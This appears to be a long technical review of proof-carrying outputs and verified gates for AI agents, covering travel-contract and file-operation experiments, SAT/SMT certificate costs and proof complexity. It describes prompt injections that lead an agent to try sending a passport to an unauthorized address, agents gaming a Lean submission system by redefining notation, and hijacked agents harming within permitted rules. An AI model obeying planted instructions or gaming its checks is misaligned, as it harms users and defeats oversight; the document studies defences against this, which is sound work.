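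In one example, the World Bank recorded the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The display program accepted only exact matches, so it showed a warning. A rule that allows rounding to two decimal places would have accepted 5.69, and one that allows rounding to whole numbers would have accepted 6. The data provider or the developer has to choose the rule, and a loose one makes the mark less informative.

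The display program computes the status itself and ignores any check marks or similar symbols in the model's text, so planted text can't forge the mark. The same method would work for solver results other than yes or no, such as the lowest possible cost of a delivery schedule.

The mark covers only the number, though. A model could put a correct 5.69 in a sentence about a different country, or describe it as inflation, and the values would still match. Showing the record's country, year and subject next to the number would help an attentive reader catch this. Solatorio also warns that users may take the mark as approval of the whole answer, and leaves the study of how people respond to it to later research. The method doesn't yet cover figures the model calculates from several records, such as ratios.

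### Explanations, qualifications and choices

Users often want to know why an answer is right, which a fixed sentence doesn't explain. A program can supply part of the explanation by showing the proof's labeled premises or the request that breaks the storage policy. The model will usually write any further explanation in its own words.

A system can show the computed conclusion first and the model's explanation below it, clearly labeled as unchecked. A persuasive explanation could still lead the user to reject the correct conclusion, for instance if it included a claim that the result was out of date. Huang and Deng scored only the final conclusion, so their experiment doesn't show how readers react when the conclusion and explanation disagree. It would be safer to give the explaining model only the verdict, the formal statement and the saved sentences, without the documents that may contain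 planted text. The system would also have to remove comments and free-form names from the formula, since planted text inside formulas worked about as well as the notes did.

Qualifications are harder to protect. "No outsider can read the files" and "no outsider can read the files, as long as the network list is complete" rest on the same verdict, but a careful administrator would act on them differently. A program can add the qualification automatically if it is a premise of the proof, but if a model writes the qualifications, planted text could lead it to omit an important one or invent one that makes a sound result look doubtful. Huang and Deng acknowledge that their yes-or-no measure would miss such partial distortions.

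A model may also have to choose which results to mention. Suppose a company checks 200 storage policies and three fail. A summary that describes ten of the successful checks and omits the failures would be true but misleading. A program can prevent this by showing the totals and every failure, but it can't decide which failure is most urgent, because that doesn't follow from the verdicts.

When a program can't compute the answer from the verdict, Huang and Deng conclude that no defense on the output can keep the reversal rate below 100%. This worst case assumes that the adversary fully controls the narration. In their own experiment, planted text had much less effect than this, even without the warning. Better models, warnings and monitors can therefore reduce the risk for such answers, but they can't provide the guarantee that a computed conclusion has.

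The experiment covered only single exchanges, but a real user might read the computed answer and then ask a follow-up question, such as "So can I publish the policy?" If the model answers from the conversation, the user is again relying on the model's unchecked account. To prevent this, the system would have to either recognize that the saved verdict settles the new question and display the matching sentence again, or label the reply as the model's own opinion.

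## Requiring a proof before a decision or action takes effect

Directly displaying the conclusion protects a person who reads an answer, but many AI agents act without showing anyone an answer first. They send documents, delete files and make payments by calling tools, programs that each carry out one kind of operation. Many tools don't enforce the rules of the organization that uses them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a customer-service tool that cancels a non-refundable reservation whenever the request is well formed. The rule against such cancellations exists only as text that the model is supposed to follow.

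A gate between the agent and its tools can require a certificate for each action. The certificate shows that the proposed action follows rules set in advance, much as proof-carrying code does for a whole program. It doesn't show that anything the agent says is true. Such a gate can contain a hijacked agent even if nobody notices the hijack, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the action.

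### A travel contract

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work this out in detail. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a model and prompt that both sides chose in advance.

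The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agency receives the fee when its agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that misbehaves:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused, no rating on record |
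| Rate the Belvedere, twice | 5 both times, since the first rating stands |
| Book the Aurora, rated 8, for €900 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from an incoming email | Refused, not the consulate |
| Collect the €300 before the visa arrives | Refused |
| Collect the €300 with the trip booked and the visa granted | Accepted |

The email was a prompt injection, and the agent tried to obey it. The Airlock did not detect the injection or the agency's interest in the commission. The agent had no other way to send the passport, because it never receives the passport's contents and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

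### From request to execution

The contract describes the situation as a state s, which records the money committed, who has received the passport, and the bookings. C(s) means that s satisfies every clause. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′ during the call or at its end. For example, a call to the tool that sends documents may leave the list of recipients unchanged or add the new recipient.

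The agent sees a view v of the state, which may hide some details. It proposes a call and attaches a proof written in Lean. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof has to establish, called the obligation. For every state s that fits the view v and satisfies C, both of these must hold:

- There is some s′ with D(i, s, s′).
- For every s′ with D(i, s, s′), C(s′) is true.

The second condition means that no possible outcome breaks a clause. The first rules out calls whose model lists no outcomes, which would otherwise satisfy the second trivially.

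If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise the call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else. In the passport example, the agent has to prove that the recipient is on the approved list. The address in the email isn't on the list, so no valid proof exists, however capable the agent is.

An agent that could choose which statement to prove would choose a trivial one. Ciliberto and colleagues mention that agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation so that the required statement meant something else. They recommend building the required statement directly in the kernel's language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

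The state can change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore keeps running a control routine, which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies how many steps of this routine may run before the call does, and the proof has to cover every state those steps could lead to. A request that takes longer expires.

A fixed rule would be simpler but stricter. A limit of €600 per night guarantees that three nights stay within €2,000, but it rejects one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. Under the contract, the agent can prove that each of these bookings is acceptable.

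### What the theorem assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a call is running. They hold for any sequence of requests and proofs, even from a malicious agent. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each accepted call or control step leads only to states that also satisfy them.

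That result is about the recorded state. To extend it to the real world and to every agent, they need seven assumptions in total:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A kernel bug lets a false proof through |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Somebody changes the recipient after the check |
| The control routine starts in a state that satisfies the clauses and preserves them | It waits too long and misses the deadline |
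| Tool models cover everything that can happen during a call | A booking adds a fee that the model omits |
| The records remain true of the world | A payment goes out without a record |
| The clauses express the intended protection | The trip satisfies them but is useless |
| The agent can act only through checked calls | The agent has its own email access |

The last assumption, isolation, restricts the agent's access and requires nothing of its behavior. Without isolation, the designers could try to include the agent's direct actions in the tool models, but no call would have a valid proof if those actions could break a clause at any time. Isolation also has to cover the company that runs the agent's model, because that company receives everything the agent sees.

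Payments show how much a tool model depends on other parties. A payment provider may charge the account before its reply arrives, so the Airlock first records the maximum amount and only then sends the instruction. The amounts then satisfy

charged ≤ authorized ≤ recorded ≤ €2,000.

The first inequality holds only if the provider respects the limit on each payment. The family can't prove that and has to rely on the provider.

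The wording of the clauses is probably the weakest point. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The formulas in their example don't mention a city, so three well-rated hotels in three different countries would satisfy them. The hotel rating is also vulnerable, because a model produces it from photos and reviews. If planted text raised a hotel's rating from 5 to 8, the agent could give a valid proof for the booking.

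The paper provides Lean proofs of its theorems but doesn't test the system on real tasks. Nobody yet knows how often an agent would find the proofs it needs in time.

### Rules that a program can decide

When a program can evaluate the rules by itself, the agent doesn't need to supply a proof. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) proved once that their rule evaluator follows the formal meaning of a policy, and the evaluator then decides each call directly. It takes its facts from the company's systems, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that similarly uses only real tool results and the user's own messages.

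Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without the gate, the models executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With the gate, they executed none, and task success fell slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%.

The drawback was much larger in their test against prompt injection. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, and attacks through material the agent reads succeeded 3.8% of the time, down from 22.3%. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents were only allowed to read data. An ordinary read-only account would probably have stopped many of the same attacks, so these figures are stronger evidence about strict permissions than about formal verification.

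Checking one call at a time can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan, and a verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan for canceling a reservation because the plan never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. A monitor still checks each call, since the agent may depart from its plan. On 207 tasks with four models, no run violated the specifications, and the task success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

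### A test with 18 unsafe file operations

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested a gate on an agent that manages files in a sandbox. The gate checks conditions such as whether a file is inside the permitted folder, who owns it, how old it is and how many files the agent has already deleted. A Lean theorem guarantees that every step of an accepted sequence satisfies its declared conditions.

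Koomullil planned to plant hostile instructions in what the agent read. In a preliminary check, the agent's model, GPT-5, refused to follow them more than 95% of the time, so the gate would have had almost nothing to block. Koomullil instead inserted 18 proposals, labeled unsafe in advance, directly into the agent's sessions. The experiment therefore measures whether the gate blocks unsafe proposals, but not how often hostile instructions lead the agent to make them.

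| Protection | Unsafe proposals blocked | Permitted deletions and similar actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Lean-checked gate | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The gate blocked 66.7% of unsafe proposals, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.4% to 88.9%. Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance and reports the result as a failure.

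None of the six misses was a checking error. Five were the first five deletions in a sequence of six. The rules allowed five deletions, and the gate blocked the sixth. The other miss was an attempt to move a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files didn't include an age limit. Koomullil counts that attempt as a miss within the scope of the rules and gives an adjusted rate of 12 out of 13. But no rule in force prohibited the move, so the gate blocked all 12 proposals that broke a rule.

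The score therefore measures how well the rules matched Koomullil's list of unsafe actions, and it is debatable whether the first five deletions belong on that list. The lead over the pattern list is more informative, although it rests on only 18 handwritten proposals.

### One acceptable outcome or all of them

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use an SMT solver as the gate. The agent describes its action in a fixed format, and a program translates the description into a formula. The solver then tests whether

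state and action and rules

can all be true together. If the formula is satisfiable, the action runs. If it's unsatisfiable, the system blocks the action.

In one test, an agent could transfer at most 500 units a day. Several smaller transfers can exceed this limit even though each one looks acceptable by itself. The solver catches this because the state includes the running total. After a transfer of 300, it rejects another 300 because the total would be 600. With five models, the guardrail blocked every attack and no legitimate transfer, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present these small scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a measure of general security.

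The satisfiability test is weaker than the obligation in the travel contract because it requires only at least one acceptable outcome, while the obligation requires every outcome to be acceptable. Suppose the agent has already committed €1,900 of the €2,000 and wants to book a taxi for €60 plus a fee between €0 and €80. The formula is satisfiable because a fee of €20 would bring the total to €1,980, so the action would run even though a fee of €80 would bring the total to €2,040. The Airlock would refuse the taxi because the total could exceed €2,000.

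A solver can test the stronger condition too. It would look for a solution to

state and action and not rules,

which describes an outcome that breaks the rules. If this formula is unsatisfiable, no outcome breaks them, and the solver can output a certificate for that. A second test should confirm that the action has at least one possible outcome, for the same reason as in the obligation.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each action has exactly one result and that the formula describes it faithfully, which makes the two tests agree. This assumption is reasonable for adding up transfers in a simulation, but much less so for a service that may charge a variable fee or an account that other people also use.

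### Decisions such as a tax bill

Some decisions have only one correct result under published rules. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output" for these decisions, with tax computation, autonomous driving and recommendations as case studies. An authority publishes a formal rule φ, and an output y complies for signed inputs x exactly when φ(x, y) = 1.

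Suppose the tax is 20% of income above €10,000, and a signed statement gives an income of €50,000. An AI system returns a bill of €8,000 with a proof that the bill follows from the rule and the statement. Independent programs check the proof before anybody acts on the bill.

Avni and colleagues add a record for later disputes. Before acting, the organization commits to the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time in a ledger that allows only additions. The entry hides these contents until the organization reveals them in an audit. The ledger doesn't make the decision more correct, but the organization can't later substitute a different proof or deny which decision it made without being detected.

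They explicitly exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the published rule. If the employer signed a false income statement, the €8,000 bill still passes the check. A program must also be able to decide the rule, and the rule must cover a limited number of cases or a limited period.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses part of the input problem for agents that send each other claims such as "a person approved this refund". The receiver treats a claim as proven only if it comes with a signed record from a service that the sender doesn't control. The record is evidence that an event happened, not a logical derivation. In a test with 712 false messages, the receiver accepted 10. All 10 cited a real event that no longer reflected the situation, such as software tests that had passed before somebody changed the code.

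### Harm within the rules

The most serious objection to these gates is that an agent can do a lot of harm without breaking a rule. Ghosh acknowledges that a hijacked agent "can still ask for anything its grants allow". In the travel example, it could comply with every clause and still book three poor-value rooms at €660 each, prefer the agency's partner hotels whenever their rating reaches 7, or do nothing until the contract expires.

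The experiments show signs of the same problem. Koomullil's gate allowed five deletions that were classified as unsafe in the test. In the injection test by Sankar and colleagues, the attacks that still succeeded must have used permitted calls or no calls at all. In their customer-service test, a model judge found violations of the written policy in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and its feedback, although no call executed with the gate and feedback broke the formal policy. The judge makes mistakes, but it also considered requirements that the formal policy left out.

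Better rules can prevent some of this harm. Reviewing a log of accepted actions can reveal a missing condition, like the age limit for moving files. Rules can also restrict combinations of actions that are harmless individually. In another scenario from Wu and colleagues, an agent may read confidential data and may connect to the public internet, but not after it has read the data. Paying the agency only for a completed trip gives the agency a reason to keep its agent from sitting idle, though the fee may not matter to a hijacker.

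These measures don't remove the need for discretion, since an agent allowed to choose a hotel can still choose a bad one. Wu and colleagues consider their method better suited to a short list of absolute prohibitions than to broad commercial rules, and they warn that if designers forget a prohibition, an agent can exploit the gap. The drop to 12.5% on ordinary tasks suggests that removing every harmful option may also remove most useful ones.

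The gate does limit the damage, and the family can calculate that limit before the agent starts. If the assumptions hold, even a hostile agent can at most spend €2,000 badly and show the passport to the consulate. It is therefore sensible to set permissions by asking what loss would be acceptable if the agent were hostile from the start. This works well for money, files and access to documents, but poorly for an agent that writes to customers in a company's name, because limiting the number of messages doesn't limit the harm a single false one can do.

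## What certificates cost

A system that requires certificates has to write, store and check them. A person or program also has to translate each question into logic, and the system rejects every correct answer it can't certify. Writing, storing and checking certificates now takes modest resources for most SAT problems. Translation and the loss of correct answers are probably bigger problems for language models.

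### Writing and checking a solver's certificate

A solver that already works in small logical steps can record them with little slowdown. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) reports that recording proofs added 7.4% on average to the running time of an SMT solver that handles questions such as whether one point in a network can reach another. The slowdown can vary a lot from problem to problem. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median slowdown of 19% for a MaxSAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. On a tenth of the problems, the solver took more than 4.6 times as long.

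Checking used to be the bottleneck. Verified checking of the SAT proof mentioned earlier went from taking about a week to taking under three seconds. The unverified checker DRAT-trim took only about 1.5 seconds on the same proof, according to Heule and colleagues. Hints explain only part of the improvement. The early verified checker also kept its clauses in lists that it had to read from the start, and it couldn't delete clauses it no longer needed. Heule and colleagues found that, among later versions that all use hints, better data structures and other changes reduced the checking time for one 5.6 GB proof from 89 minutes to just over 4. Computing the hints for that proof took DRAT-trim another 20 minutes.

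A solver that writes its own hints avoids this extra step, and a checker can read the certificate while the solver is still running. Lammich tested this on 151 problems. The verified checker increased computation by about 6% and memory use by 80%, and the certified answer arrived 10% later than an uncertified one. With an older verified checker, cake_lpr, the delay was 43% on the 138 problems it could handle.

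A soundness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified a checker for SAT proofs. On large proofs, it was as fast on one core as the best unverified checker in the comparison, and on eight cores it took 38% of that checker's time.

Optimization problems are still slow to certify, because the proof has to show that no better solution exists. In the MaxSAT experiment, checking took a median of 43 times as long as solving, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median of 5.9 times for a related problem. Both figures come from the same checker, VeriPB, with no attempt to speed up the checking, so they may fall. The second paper also shows why checking may be worth the time, since the proofs exposed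 nine cases where Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, had wrongly claimed that a solution was the best possible.

How well certification works for SMT solvers depends on the program that produces the queries. Philipp certified all 3,726 queries that Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, sent to the solver z3 for a set of 20 programs. Certifying the answers and checking part of Verus's own translation took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus took. But for one large program, this work took 545 seconds, compared with 75 for Verus. Philipp designed the certificate format for queries from Verus, so other SMT problems could be harder to certify.

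Memory can also limit proof production. In *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019), about 30% of the solved problems needed more than 8 GB. Mohamed and colleagues found that Lean-SMT, which relies only on Lean's small kernel, usually took at most ten times as long to check a proof as Ethos, an ordinary program.

### Many cores, one proof

A certificate can delay an answer even when it takes little computation. Large solvers divide a search among hundreds or thousands of processor cores, which exchange learned clauses as they work. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) reviews an earlier method that combined the reasoning from all the cores into a single file. With 1,520 cores, assembling the file took about as long as solving the problem, and checking it took about twice as long. The checker used only one core, so it added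 little computation, but the user waited about four times as long for a certified answer as for an uncertified one.

Checking every core's work in real time reduces the checking overhead at least tenfold, but leaves no proof for anyone else to examine. Götz and colleagues propose a format in which each core has its own proof file and the files are checked in parallel. SAtRes found that a formally verified version of real-time checking took less than 20% longer than an unverified one.

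Competition rules show how much computation solver developers currently consider acceptable. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports limits of 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 seconds for checking. If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. Checking usually took about as long as solving, and much less with hints, but some large proofs caused crashes on machines with 30 GB of memory.

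Under the 2026 rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers with techniques that nobody can yet certify compete in a separate experimental track, and parallel solvers only have to supply satisfying assignments. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) says the group's parallel solver with real-time checking did significantly worse than the group's uncertified entry. The certified version also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

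### Proofs too large to keep

The largest certificates come from mathematics. In 2016, a SAT solver showed that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, one group contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). A year later, another computation showed that Schur number five is 160. This means that five colors are enough to color the numbers from 1 to 160, but not the numbers from 1 to 161, so that a, b and a + b never all have the same color.

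| | Proof size | Solving (CPU years) | Checking (CPU years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | Almost 200 TB | 4 | 1.8 |
| Schur number five, without hints | 0.88 PB, compressed | 14 | – |
| Schur number five, with hints | 2.18 PB, compressed | – | 35 |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB), so the hints more than doubled the size of the Schur proof. Hints make a proof faster to check but increase the storage it needs.

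Compression reduced the Pythagorean proof to 14 TB, which was still too large to share. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) offers 68 GB of files that describe how the search was split into cases. With these files, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000. But the download link was dead in August 2026, as Szeider (2026) found in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*.

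Another option is to store nothing. *Happy Ending* (2024) proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon, and its solver sent the certificates directly to a verified checker. Szeider solved the problem again and checked 174 TB of certificates without saving any. Checking took an estimated 21% of the processor time used for solving. A checker can also save memory by discarding deleted clauses, which reduced the memory needed for one 491 GB certificate from 23 GB to under 4 GB.

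Certificates that are too large to keep aren't available when somebody wants to check the results again. Szeider's large run used an early version of the software, which recorded the results in a form that can't be safely combined into one theorem. Szeider therefore doesn't claim the theorem, and fixing this would require solving everything again. A company that certifies its storage policies can avoid this problem because its certificates are small enough to keep.

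### Compiling and rechecking Lean proofs

Buzzard writes in a post on Xena that he finally compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. By contrast, de Moura reports that the verified kernel con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The source text of a Lean proof often contains instructions such as "simplify this" or "find a suitable lemma". To compile this text, Lean has to carry out the instructions, which can mean trying many possibilities before one works. Rechecking starts from the finished, explicit proof, so the kernel doesn't repeat the failed attempts. A SAT solver and its checker divide the work in much the same way.

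Mathlib is also smaller, with about 2.5 million lines, roughly a fifth as many as the Fermat proof. The 100 seconds don't include compiling it. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need about nine minutes for the Fermat proof. This estimate is rough because some lines take far more work to check than others. De Moura also warns that the current way of passing proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines.

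In principle, the supplier of a proof could do the part that takes the most computation. The user would compile only the statement, receive the explicit proof as a file and recheck it. This would be safe even with a dishonest supplier, because the user does not have to trust the source text or the proof search.

A quick recheck can also be misleading. Szeider's tool turns a SAT certificate into a Lean theorem by running a verified checker as compiled code. Lean records the outcome as an additional axiom, which the kernel accepts without rerunning the checker. Later rechecks of the theorem are fast because they skip the certificate. A system that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would reject such a theorem. Producing the theorem also takes about 15 times as much processor time as getting a plain verdict from Lammich's checker, but the theorem can serve as a step in a larger Lean proof.

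### Translating questions and checking a model's steps

Some questions are much easier to formalize than others. The program that wrote the Pythagorean problem as a SAT formula had 19 lines of code, short enough for a person to check by eye, while the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of what Mathlib already contains.

Reviewing a formalization can take more work than writing it. Philipp's agents wrote a formal description of the intermediate language that Verus uses. Four of six independent reviews found serious errors in it, including one that let a false query pass as both validated and certified. The agents' own validation program had reported complete success every time. Such reviews are practical for a rule that a company will use thousands of times, but not for a chatbot that formalizes each new question.

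Using language models to check the steps raises the cost. FaithSieve increases token use 137-fold, so at the same price per token, a one-cent answer would cost about $1.37.

In Theoria, the system by Saldivar and Slivinski, a ten-step solution with one judge per step takes at least 13 model calls before any repairs: two to solve the problem and rewrite the solution, one to check the starting assumptions, and ten to judge the steps. The step judges can work at the same time, so the delay grows less than the number of calls. The model that rewrites solutions can reject a bad one before Theoria calls any judges, which saves money.

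### When certification is worth the money

An uncertified answer may still be correct. In the hitting-set experiment, the solver handled 746 problems without writing proofs and 741 with them, and the checker finished 712 of those proofs within its ten-hour limit. Requiring a checked proof therefore reduced the number of accepted answers by 34, or 4.6%.

The loss is much larger for ordinary reasoning. Theoria certified 96 correct answers to 185 expert problems, while the model that proposed the answers got about 155 right. So about 59 of the 80 answers that Theoria did not certify were probably correct.

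A simple formula can combine these costs. Let c be coverage and p precision. Let k be the average cost of translating, proving and checking per question, a the cost of an abstention (for example, having a person answer instead), and w the cost of accepting a wrong answer. The expected cost per question is

E = k + (1 − c)a + c(1 − p)w.

Suppose k is $1, a is $20 and w is $100. These prices are invented, but Theoria's results supply realistic rates: c = 0.568 and p = 0.914. Then

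E = 1 + 0.432 × 20 + 0.568 × 0.086 × 100 ≈ $14.50.

Accepting every answer unchecked would cost about $16.20 per question, because 16.2% are wrong. Sending every question to a person would cost $20, assuming the person is always right. Certification is the cheapest of the three, but only slightly.

The cost of a wrong answer, w, matters most. With the other numbers unchanged, certification is cheapest only if w is between about $85 and $213. Below that range, it's cheaper to accept the mistakes. Above it, the 8.6% of certified answers that are wrong cost so much that it's cheaper to have a person answer everything. If precision rose to 99% at the same coverage, the upper limit would rise to about $1,800. High-stakes questions therefore need something close to a sound checker and a carefully reviewed formal statement.

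The formula can also show that an elaborate check isn't worthwhile. If nobody is interfering, simple ratings of whole solutions are the better choice, since they matched Theoria's precision and cost less. Theoria's advantage appeared only with planted errors, so anyone who expects an attack should take c and p from tests with planted errors, not from ordinary use.

### Attacks that only cause delay or cost

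An adversary who can't get a false claim accepted can still make certification slow, expensive or impossible. Security engineers call this denial of service. In the formula, such an attack raises k or lowers c.

Text planted in a document could raise k by making a model reason for longer, as unrelated passages did in the earlier experiments on tampered reasoning. It could also lower c by causing derivations to fail or formulas to time out.

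Szeider tested ten changes that damaged a stored certificate or the checker's saved state. All ten stopped the process and none produced a theorem, as soundness requires, but an attacker who only wanted to prevent an answer would have succeeded every time. Stored certificates help with recovery. After an interruption, Szeider's tool rechecks only the unfinished pieces of a stored certificate, whereas with a streamed one it has to solve again from the start of the interrupted case.

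A limit on time and memory caps the damage from a single question. If the system spends at most K on each attempt and then passes the question to a person, the expected cost can't exceed K + a, even when every certificate fails. In the example, a $3 limit makes this maximum $23, compared with $14.50 normally and $100 for a wrong answer. The cap holds only if the system never falls back on the model's unchecked answer.

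The certificate format affects how easy it is to limit checking time. When every step has hints, the checker's work depends mainly on the certificate's size, so limiting the size also limits the time. A short proof without hints can require a long search, and a short Lean proof can require a long computation.

Limits on individual questions don't protect the people who handle the abstentions. At Theoria's coverage, a company with 1,000 questions a day would pass about 430 to its staff. An attack that blocked every certificate would more than double their workload. Each abstention would then mean a longer wait for an answer, and a manager might suspend the certificate requirement to clear the backlog, which would give the adversary a chance to get false answers through. Separate limits for each customer or document source would make it harder for one attacker to use up the capacity everyone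 shares. A log of failures by source could also help detect sabotage, since a single rejection looks the same whether it came from sabotage or a hard question.

Refusing to act without a certificate isn't always safe. If a company requires a certificate before it changes a storage policy, an attacker who blocks the certificate normally only keeps the old policy in place. But if the old policy exposes private files and the new one would fix that, the delay helps the attacker. The company therefore needs a separate emergency procedure, such as one that lets an administrator remove access, but not grant it, without a certificate.

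## Questions that have no usable certificate

Even with a faithful formal statement, a sound checker and a generous budget, a system may be unable to certify a true answer. The shortest certificate may be too long to write down. For some kinds of claim, no sound checker can confirm all the true ones. Many everyday questions have no answer that can be proved from known facts.

### Why "unsatisfiable" can need a long certificate

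A satisfying assignment is always a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable. Whether an unsatisfiable formula always has a short certificate too depends on an open problem, which is whether NP and coNP are the same class of yes-or-no questions. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

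The question "Does this formula have a solution?" is in NP, and a fast program can translate every other question in NP into this form. When the answer to an NP question is "no", its translation is an unsatisfiable formula. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate, that certificate would also certify the "no", so every question in NP would be in coNP. The same argument works in the other direction, so NP would equal coNP.

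Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. A disproof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still open.

If NP and coNP differ, no proof format can keep the proofs of all logical truths short. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives Cook and Reckhow's general definition of a proof system, which amounts to any fast checker that is sound and accepts at least one proof of every logical truth. Under that assumption, every such system has formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the formula's length.

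### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

For some formats, showing that a question has no usable certificate requires no assumption about NP. By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. In the corresponding formula, the variable p(i, j) means that pigeon i sits in hole j. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons prevents both from sitting there. Eleven pigeons and ten holes need 110 variables and 561 clauses.

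In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with n, the number of holes. Certificates that use only reverse unit propagation (RUP), the kind most top SAT solvers write, also grow exponentially, because each RUP step translates into a modest number of resolution steps.

Beame and Pitassi later found a simpler argument, here for n pigeons and n − 1 holes:

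1. They rewrite each clause without negations, so that it just lists pigeon–hole pairs. Every refutation must then contain a very wide clause, with at least 2n²/9 pairs.
2. Consider all the clauses with at least n²/10 pairs. Some pair appears in at least a tenth of them. Put that pigeon in that hole. These clauses are now true and drop out, and the rest refutes the puzzle with one pigeon and one hole fewer.
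3. Repeat until no clause with n²/10 pairs is left. If the refutation had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, this uses up less than a third of the pigeons.
4. The remaining puzzle still has more than two thirds of the pigeons, and by step 1 its refutation needs a clause with more than n²/10 pairs. This is a contradiction, so the refutation must have had at least 2^(n/20) clauses.

With 2,000 pigeons, that is at least 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, or about 10³⁰.

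People see the answer immediately because they can count, which resolution does very badly. A different formalization makes the certificate trivial. Let each p(i, j) be 0 or 1, and write the rules as inequalities, so that each pigeon's numbers add up to at least 1 and each hole's numbers add up to at most 1. Adding all the inequalities gives the contradiction n + 1 ≤ n. This is a Farkas certificate in which every multiplier is 1.

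The DRAT format also allows short proofs, because its RAT rule lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Stephen Cook found the trick in 1976. Suppose eleven pigeons did fit into ten holes. Remove pigeon 11 and hole 10. If another pigeon was sitting in hole 10, move it to the hole that pigeon 11 has left. Now ten pigeons fit into nine holes. The new variable

q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, 10) and p(11, j))

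describes this smaller arrangement. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole, which a few clauses refute. The length of the whole proof grows only like n⁴.

A solver still has to find the right abbreviations, and most solvers don't search for them. A user may therefore never get a short proof, even when one exists.

Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that, like the pigeon puzzles, random formulas with three literals per clause and enough clauses per variable almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. For proof systems as strong as DRAT, nobody has proved that any formula needs a very long proof. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a page that tracks open problems, still listed the question as open in December 2026, even for a weaker system.

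### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the SAT problem for clauses with at most three literals. According to ETH, there is a fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. Algorithms found by AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives OpenAI's running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses as

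(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

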